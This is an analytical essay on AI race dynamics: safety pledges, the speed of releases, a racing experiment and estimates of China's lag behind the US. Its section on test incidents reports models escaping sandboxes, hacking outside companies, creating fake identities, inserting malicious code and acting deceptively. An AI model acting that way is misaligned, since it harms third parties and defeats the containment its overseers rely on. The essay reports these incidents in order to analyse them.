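The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", but the policy's second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, but they consider a dangerous release more likely now because breaking a public pledge would have damaged the company's reputation.

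Anthropic had other reasons besides competition. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies might have helped, but more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Some of the safeguards were also more than any single company could achieve. The research organization RAND had described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". A company with no rivals would have faced the same security problem, although it could have waited for the laboratory results.

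The new policy has a set of promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, it will match them, again delaying if it has to. It makes no similar promise for a close race against a careless rival. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts much the same behavior, since the leader in that model can afford to be careful only when it is well ahead. (Anthropic has since adopted a speed limit of its own.)

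Rivals had earlier pushed each other to do more on safety. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones, and 11 other companies eventually followed. The policy also led Anthropic to develop better filters to block requests about chemical and biological weapons. So the "race to the top" did happen, at least for written policies and some safeguards. Williams and Freund worry that now that Anthropic has retreated from its pledge, the companies that copied it might do the same.

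A developer can loosen a rule without caring less about safety. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders can't easily tell such an adjustment from a real weakening unless the company explains what it changed and why.

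### What departing staff said

Two resignations in autumn 2026 gave some idea of the pressure inside the companies. Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic for three years, said neither company was acting responsibly, but didn't call their safety work fake. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon complained that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

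Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. He thought the company was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). His comments confirm that senior staff take the danger seriously and keep working, but not that Anthropic has skipped any particular precaution because of a rival.

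David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in October with an essay in The Atlantic (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). He added that he and his colleagues were so busy that they "seldom had the chance to consider big changes" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

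Robinson also criticized the safety experience of OpenAI's staff. In three and a half years there, Robinson never met a colleague with experience making airplanes fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down. A company without competitors could have the same gap, and hiring would partly fix it. But Robinson doubted that OpenAI would change enough on its own and wanted "stronger incentives for safety" from outside.

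OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was strengthening its security and monitoring and working more with outside testers. Pusateri added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", and OpenAI had already done both.

People who resign in protest aren't typical of the staff, and their view of the whole industry may be no better than anyone else's. Robinson's description of the pace deserves more weight, because Robinson had to write the safety reports on time.

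### When models under test broke into real systems

Developers test a model's hacking skills in a sandbox, a set of computers meant to be closed off from the outside world. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out during safety testing and, with no person directing the attack, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Anthropic and Meta also reported similar escapes, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. In some, the models tried to create fake online identities or insert malicious code into a public software project.

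One explanation is that developers had never tested models this good at hacking and didn't know what the models would do. Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, told Axios that researchers were worried because the problem was older and more widespread than they first thought. Chan said a deeper difficulty is that people will struggle to build a sandbox that can hold something much smarter than they are.

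But some of the test environments had ordinary flaws. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which it had told its models they were in a simulation, although a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, which Anthropic counted as a fault in the models. The configuration error was human, and an independent check of the network before each test might have caught it. Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants fits these cases well, because nuclear plants use layers of protection to keep one mistake from causing a disaster.

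OpenAI's later precautions also suggest that it could have done more. By November it was running frontier training without live internet access and had a central system that could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Neither measure needed a scientific breakthrough, though removing internet access makes it harder to train a model for work that involves using the internet.

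Haste can also leave a developer unaware of what its agents have done. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that agents it believed to be OpenAI's had made unapproved edits to its wikis and might have contributed to a partial outage in May, two months before the Hugging Face breach. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI later searched 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. If OpenAI had monitored its agents more closely from the start, it would already have known much of what it was searching for.

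Both explanations are probably partly right. Ignorance explains why developers were surprised by how far the models would go, while the configuration error and the late monitoring look more like a lack of care. It's less clear that competition caused the lack of care. Four competing companies had similar failures, which we would expect if competition were to blame, but also if the whole industry had overlooked the same risk. How developers act from now on will be a better test, since none of them can still claim not to know that a model might leave its sandbox.

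### When OpenAI slowed down

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, its newest model. A simple theory of racing would not predict this pause, which Axios called possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of cybersecurity concerns. The pause was due to last two weeks and covered some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results).

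OpenAI later imposed a longer list of restrictions. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. Constantin reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model failed the company's safety tests. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. It also prepares "safety cases", which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. It says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

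These decisions count against the idea that competition makes stopping too risky for any developer. OpenAI gave up a planned product launch and working time on its best models. No law forced it to, and OpenAI did not wait for its rivals to do the same.

The pauses are weaker evidence that competition does no harm. They were short, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra, in November. They also came after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, when customers and politicians were paying attention. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. Those faults would annoy paying customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. Holding back a reliable, popular model because it might help someone make a pathogen would be stronger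 evidence of restraint.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, told Axios that keeping people in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". He may be right, but the pauses show that developers can sometimes slow down more than their executives suggest.

### An experiment with 338 volunteers

It's hard to know how real companies would have behaved without rivals or with different ones. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han therefore set up an artificial race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited volunteers online and paired them as competing technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

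In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Players also earned points in each round:

| Player's choice | Points if the rival chooses Safe | Points if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and each extra round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so players couldn't plan a final sprint. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points. If the players were tied, they split the prize.

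Unsafe choices were risky because a player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with how often the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent in different versions of the game. When the maximum was 60 percent, a player who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. They also expected players who liked risk in a separate test to choose Unsafe more often, but the test did not usefully predict their choices. Many players chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90 percent, though a player who won by choosing only Unsafe had a 90 percent chance of losing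 everything.

The clearest of the other patterns was that players responded to their rivals. When two players were level, a player who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. This resembles the clause in OpenAI's framework that lets the company relax its safeguards after a rival has released a risky system.

Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, but the evidence for this is thin. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the effect was, if anything, slightly reversed. "Fear of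 falling behind" is an interpretation, since the analysis used players' positions and choices, not their feelings.

Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so somebody else should check them with new volunteers. The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful than they would be alone, because every player had a rival. And a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The experiment makes it more plausible that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, but it gives little evidence of how strongly that happens between real companies, which have lawyers, customers and reputations to protect.

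### American rivals or China?

A US rule that binds all American companies could relieve much of the pressure to cut safety work if they are mainly responding to one another, but it might not reduce that pressure at all if they are mainly responding to China.

The companies' own statements don't specify which rivals they mean. OpenAI's clause refers to "another frontier AI developer", and Anthropic's policy to "competitors". News reports differ on this point. City AM attributed the shorter tests of 2025 to a race with Google, Meta and xAI, while TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) emphasized open-weight models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. Both were summarizing the same Financial Times story, so neither is good evidence of which rivals OpenAI's managers had in mind.

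The timing fits both accounts. DeepSeek had surprised the industry with its R1 model in January 2025, three months before the story, but OpenAI had American competitors throughout. Companies also have a reason to talk about China in public, because the need to beat China is a better argument against regulation than the need to beat Google.

American rivals probably affect decisions about when to release a model more than Chinese ones do, because a rival with an equally good model ready is usually American. A Chinese company several months behind puts less pressure on a developer to launch by a particular date. Axios likewise linked the testing problems of July 2026 to American companies racing to release new models. Cheap Chinese open-weight models are a partial exception, since they can win customers who don't need the best model.

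China may have a larger indirect effect. Anthropic partly blamed its retreat on a political climate that favored competitiveness over safety, and the Trump administration's main argument for that priority is the race with China. Fear of China can therefore help prevent safety rules that would limit all American developers, even if those developers feel pressure only from one another.

Records of individual launches would be better evidence. If managers moved a date forward or cut a test short, their emails and meeting notes might show which competitor they were discussing. Embedded evaluators and the outside auditors that companies have promised to hire under the White House accord could see these records if they were allowed to ask for them.

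Researchers could also compare how long developers test their models after different rivals' releases. If testing time usually shrank after a strong release from Google but not after one from DeepSeek, that would point to American competition as the cause, although there are so few major releases that a coincidence could look like a pattern. Researchers could compare markets too. Chinese companies have little chance of selling AI to the US military, so if developers rush their military products as much as the ones they sell worldwide, Chinese competition for customers can't be the main reason.

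A rule that slowed every American developer equally would be the best test of whether the pressure comes mainly from American or Chinese rivals. If companies used the extra time to run safety checks they had been skipping, and kept doing so when a strong Chinese model appeared, the pressure had probably come mainly from American rivals. If they asked for exemptions whenever a new Chinese model appeared, Chinese competition would look more important, though some companies might ask for exemptions anyway.

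## How could leading the field make a country safer?

People who want the United States to lead in frontier AI can accept that competition sometimes makes developers careless. They argue that being ahead does enough good to outweigh this, for five reasons:

- Leading companies have the money, chips and staff for safety research.
- A country with a lead has time to be careful.
- Other companies copy the leader's safety practices.
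- The leader meets new dangers first, so it can warn people and fix what it finds.
- As long as the United States leads, an authoritarian rival doesn't.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and influential version of this case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to decide the balance of military power, and he thought a comfortable American lead would also leave room to get safety right. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, describes one possible future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, and another in which Chinese models are only a few months behind.

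### Money, chips and people

Safety researchers need advanced models to study. Amodei argued in September 2026 that slowing AI development in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and the companies that build them have the best access.

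Those companies are also rich. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to the documents it filed before selling shares to the public, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that the share sale in November raised more than $81 billion.

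No reliable public figure seems to exist for how much of this money Anthropic or any other leading developer spends on safety. Amodei says Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and explaining AI risks, but doesn't give a number. The reported share of OpenAI's computing power was for its superalignment team alone.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) attempts to estimate the share by counting publications. Its author admitted in a forum copy of the analysis that the count may be a poor measure of what people want to know. A company might publish its safety research and keep its other research secret, which would make the safety share look too large. Even a dollar figure would need careful reading, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

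A leading AI company could far outspend a well-funded outsider on safety with a small share of its budget. One percent of Anthropic's computing commitments, for illustration, would be $8 billion. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed just over $200 million, about a fortieth as much, to LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that won't scheme against people.

Whether that is enough depends on how fast the danger grows. If a company doubles its safety research while its models become dangerous three times as quickly, its safety work falls further behind. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". That is one former employee's judgment, but it is consistent with Gan's model, in which extra safety spending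 left the risk high as long as the labs kept racing.

Talented staff are another of the leader's advantages, and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, wants some of them to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) grants that employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He isn't a neutral adviser, because he founded LawZero and would like some of these people to work there.

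Bengio's advice probably suits some jobs better than others. A researcher who can delay a dangerous launch may do more good inside the company, while someone whose work mostly helps the next model ship on time may do more good outside, as Benton hopes to at the testing organization METR. But if every cautious employee followed Bengio's advice, the companies would still have their chips and would lose the people most likely to object.

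### Time to be careful

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead lets the leader take more care. Anthropic makes the same argument about the United States and China. If Chinese developers are close behind, it says, American companies will feel pressure to release models without sensible tests, and governments will hesitate to regulate. A lead of a year or two would give democracies "breathing room". Anthropic also expects China to be more willing to cooperate on safety if the United States is well ahead.

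Aschenbrenner similarly wanted the United States to be able to use up part of its lead on extra safety work at the most dangerous moment, when AI was improving fastest. He thought a lead of one or two years would make this possible, but one or two months would be too short.

A country that slows down to work on safety loses part of its lead unless its rivals slow down too. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it to work on alignment. That is about as long as the whole lead Anthropic hopes for. Suppose the United States is 18 months ahead and slows down enough to lose 12 of them. If China doesn't slow down, the American lead shrinks to six months, which is close to the tight race Anthropic wants to avoid.

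A national lead also doesn't protect a company that slows down alone, because it would still fall behind its American rivals. The lead gives companies time to be careful only if something makes American developers slow down together.

Companies leading the field have sometimes given up part of their advantage. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. For example, in April 2026 it released Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected partners. OpenAI also lost time to pauses later that year.

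The bigger commitments are less reassuring. Mowshowitz read the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not limit its pace unless the whole industry did. He also found that its core business plan was recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its own successors, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. In November Amodei proposed a framework for legislation that included speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and said Anthropic had taken its first voluntary steps toward following the framework. So far, leading companies have shown that they will delay particular models, but not that they would give up first place.

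### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that in a "race to the top", a company shows that a careful practice is possible, and market pressure then leads its competitors to adopt it. The term doesn't mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is hiring. Many people have joined Anthropic because they liked one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and competitors can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

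Amodei has an obvious stake in this account, but the spread of safety policies after 2023 supports it. A leader can also help turn a voluntary practice into law. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic backed laws in California, New York and Illinois to make developers more open about safety. A law still applies if the company that started the practice changes its mind, as Anthropic did about its promise to pause.

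The influence seems weaker abroad. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Hiring can't create much pressure between companies that mostly recruit from different groups of people.

Amodei also concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A better model shows competitors what is possible and gives them a reason to hurry. They can also train their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close partly by distilling American models. The leader can therefore make the whole industry both more careful and faster. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

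In a footnote, Amodei says the race to the top still works for a company that isn't in the lead, but less powerfully. If a company in second or third place can set much of the same example, it can do so without pushing the frontier forward, which makes the race to the top a weaker reason to be first.

A leader may also promote the standards that suit it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require tests and audits that the company already carries out. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a rule is easier to defend if one company has shown that it can comply. The greater risk is that a leader is unlikely to campaign for standards it would fail.

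The harshest attack on Anthropic's reputation came on November 18, 2026, the day before its shares went on sale. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They say it warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet "races to build it first". They also accuse it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules.

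The charge that Anthropic is racing has some support, since its filing described self-improving AI as central to its business. Anthropic also weakened its best-known pledge, but it is unfair to say it did so "quietly", because it published the new policy and gave its reasons. The statement is less useful as a guide to what would be safer, because its signatories include both the founder of PauseAI, which wants AI development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting technology to advance faster.

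Their complaint about branding matters for the race to the top even if they are wrong about Anthropic, because Amodei's mechanism works through reputation. If staff and investors reward a company for appearing careful and can't see whether it is, competitors will learn to appear careful too. The rewards will follow real precautions only if outsiders have some way to check what a company does.

### When customers pay for safety

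*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how much companies would invest in safety if they cared only about profit. In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, it hurts the agency's reputation but not the provider's.

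The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, then bargains with each agency over the price. The agencies then add whatever training they want and compete for customers.

The agencies have a strong reason to invest, because an agency whose chatbot makes fewer expensive mistakes has lower costs and can win business from the others. Each agency ignores that part of its gain is another agency's loss, so they generally do more safety training than would maximize the industry's total profit. With five agencies that offer fairly similar services, and one reasonable choice for the other numbers in Tsoy's formulas, they do about 50 percent more.

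Firms can do more safety training than would maximize profit and still do too little, because profit doesn't account for harm to the public that never costs a company anything. Fiercer competition can also reduce the total amount of safety training, because firms that earn less have less to gain from protecting their business.

The provider has a weaker reason to invest. It benefits from a safer model only by charging more for it, and the agencies bargain to keep part of that benefit. If the provider keeps half, and its general training is only partly useful for the agencies' particular tasks, it might do about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. The agencies as a group would pay for more, but each negotiates its price separately.

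A frontier developer that sells access to its models is in the position of the provider in Tsoy's model. Banks and hospitals might compete to offer the safest AI service while the developer of the underlying model still does too little about safety. However, Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it can't show whether competition between OpenAI and Anthropic would help. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. The model therefore gives some support to the race to the top for risks like bad advice from a chatbot, but none for risks like help with a biological weapon.

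### Finding dangers first

Encryption keeps messages, payments and passwords secret by relying on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to make public. They haven't said which encryption methods are affected, how they found the weaknesses or exactly when.

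Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, had urged their operators to switch faster to post-quantum cryptography (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). These newer methods are meant to withstand quantum computers, and they rely on different mathematics that doesn't have the weaknesses the AI models found.

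This is probably the best example so far of a lead making a country safer. The weaknesses had always been there, so a hostile intelligence service could have found them first, told nobody and used them to read other people's secrets. Because two American companies found and reported them, the government could warn people before any known attack.

While the details are secret, it is hard to judge how much harm this prevented. American officials said the recent advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). But Otto notes that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

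A warning helps only if people can act on it before someone else makes the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the world's most capable technology companies, had planned to take several more years to switch their own systems. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, which could be almost seven months after the announcement. A small hospital or a water company will probably need longer. In May, Anthropic estimated that the American lead was "at least several months". If that is still about right, a Chinese developer could have similar models before many American organizations have switched. A lead of two years would protect far more of them.

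Even a quick switch can't protect encrypted messages that someone has already recorded and can try to read later. Other researchers also now know from the announcement that there is something to find. Two companies made the discovery independently, which suggests that a third with equally good models could make it too. Anthropic and OpenAI can delay that by withholding their methods, but probably not for very long.

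Fixing software flaws is easier than replacing an encryption method. After Firefox's developers got access to Mythos Preview, they fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, and they can send a fix to users within days. To replace an encryption method, many organizations have to find and change every place they use it.

The case is better evidence for being ahead than for going as fast as possible. The two companies could give a warning because they had very capable models and tested them before release. They could have given the same warning at half the speed if they were still ahead of everyone hostile. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She is right that American restraint wouldn't stop them, so a slowdown longer than the lead would be dangerous.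 A shorter one would still leave the United States first, though with less time to make repairs.

The companies' testing also mattered. A developer that skipped these tests to launch sooner might have released a model that could break encryption, and found out only when its customers did. Being first is useful only if the developer checks what its model can do, and intense competition pressures developers to cut back on such checks.

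The finder's choices also matter. The NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, so it had some reason to keep the weaknesses secret and use them. Instead it called for a faster switch, but other countries had to rely on Washington to make that choice.

Finally, the models that found the weaknesses are dangerous, because a thief who copied their weights might be able to find the same weaknesses again. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. If those protections fail, someone else could carry out attacks with models that the country paid to develop.

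### Keeping the lead from an authoritarian rival

Anthropic points out that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview before any American company did, the Chinese Communist Party would have been the first to have a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks without human help. The Party could have used it to get further into American infrastructure before anyone there knew which flaws to repair.

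Anthropic also worries about repression and war. Dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people can refuse, but AI might do the work instead. Amodei has warned that a Chinese lead would allow China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts most of this argument without demonstrating it. He asks what the lead is in, how large it is, how long it lasts and what it lets one country do to another. A country with a better model still needs minerals, factories, energy, engineers and trained military units to field drones, and its rival might lead in all of these.

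Those questions have better answers for hacking than for drones. Stealing secrets doesn't require a factory, and a few months could be long enough to steal many of them. The Mythos and cryptography cases both involve a specific ability, a specific target and a defense that takes time to build. People who claim that a Chinese lead in AI would decide a war have to explain many more steps.

Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's position, because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes, when he writes about China, that it will obey the Chinese government. The two fears are compatible, since nobody knows yet how controllable advanced AI will be, but they call for different policies. Which country has advanced AI first matters a great deal if people can control it. If they can't, the winner will lose control too, and a faster American program would only make that happen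 sooner.

Bengio takes the second possibility seriously enough to reject the argument from China altogether. He thinks neither country, nor any of the companies, is ready to build AI safely. He says each American company claims it must win because only it would use AI morally, and he rejects that claim too.

Anthropic could reply that some developers are less ready than others. It cites a US government test in which a 2025 model from DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards. The American models tested complied with 8 percent. This difference matters for protection against criminals and terrorists, but it doesn't show that American developers are better at keeping control of an AI that has goals of its own.

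A country can also stay ahead without hurrying, because a lead grows when the follower slows down. Anthropic's three main proposals are to stop China from getting around the limits on advanced chips, to prevent distillation, and to promote American AI abroad. None of them requires an American developer to skip a test. But a rival that feels shut out may become more desperate, which can cancel the benefit of a longer lead.

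Anthropic agrees with critics of the race such as Arbel and Tokson that the word "race" can give the false impression of a finish line, after which one side has won for good. If there is no finish line, the United States would have to keep its lead through every new generation of models. A shortcut that seems worth the risk once would then be tempting every few months, and the risks would add up.

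## How far ahead is the United States, and is China running the same race?

A country can use its lead to test its models or repair its software only if the lead lasts long enough. In 2026, most careful estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Other estimates ranged from about five weeks to a year, mostly because people were measuring different things.

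### Turning test scores into months

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests AI models, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) treated AI models like students taking the same exam. It gave each model an ability score and each problem a difficulty score, choosing the scores that best predicted which models solved which problems:

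**chance of solving a problem = σ(ability − difficulty)**

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals its ability, and a higher chance of solving an easier one.

On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a problem, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a problem, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

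CAISI converted the points into months by finding when American models had been about as good as DeepSeek V4 Pro. That was about eight months earlier, when OpenAI released GPT-5.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. The company had reported tests on which its model did well, while CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that outside developers could not practice on. DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 were almost level in mathematics. But DeepSeek's model solved 32 percent of CAISI's hacking problems, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5. On an unpublished software test, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

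The Decoder suspected CAISI of having a political agenda and pointed to an independent index on which the gap had stayed roughly constant instead of widening. That is a fair objection to the trend CAISI reported, but CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap looks reasonable. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier was American.

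The gap then seems to have narrowed. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), published by Epoch AI, reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index, since January. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The four-month estimate is less certain than it looks, because Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months.

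In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. It had beaten the best American models at designing web pages. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, compares two broader indexes. Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on one that gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short coding tasks, and about five months behind on Epoch's index.

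Kimi K3 was also well behind at hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American testers had models attack a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the American models took full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported an earlier finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that open-weight models were four to seven months behind at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

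| Who measured | What they compared with the American or closed frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, in Clark | Open-weight models at hacking, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
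| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on an index of everyday usefulness, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 percent, "the lowest on record". But when two models both score close to full marks on an easy test, a difference of a few points can hide a large difference in what they can do on harder problems.

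The latest reports on the gap are mixed. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said in late November that the gap could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. A week later, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model had matched one American model within 93 days. Moonshot's model was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on a separate index.

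### What the public scores leave out

All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. How long China will take to match today's best American model matters more for national safety. The two periods are equal only if China improves at the rate the United States did.

In July, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind by the backward measure. But it also estimated that if Moonshot and its rival Z.ai kept improving at the same rate, they would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview only in late December, almost nine months after its limited release in April. This forecast is rough, since the range for the two companies was roughly six and a half to twelve and a half months.

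Companies also use their best models before the public can. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026. The public first got a model of about the same ability three and a half months later, when Fable 5 came out in June. A comparison of only public models in May would have missed Mythos Preview.

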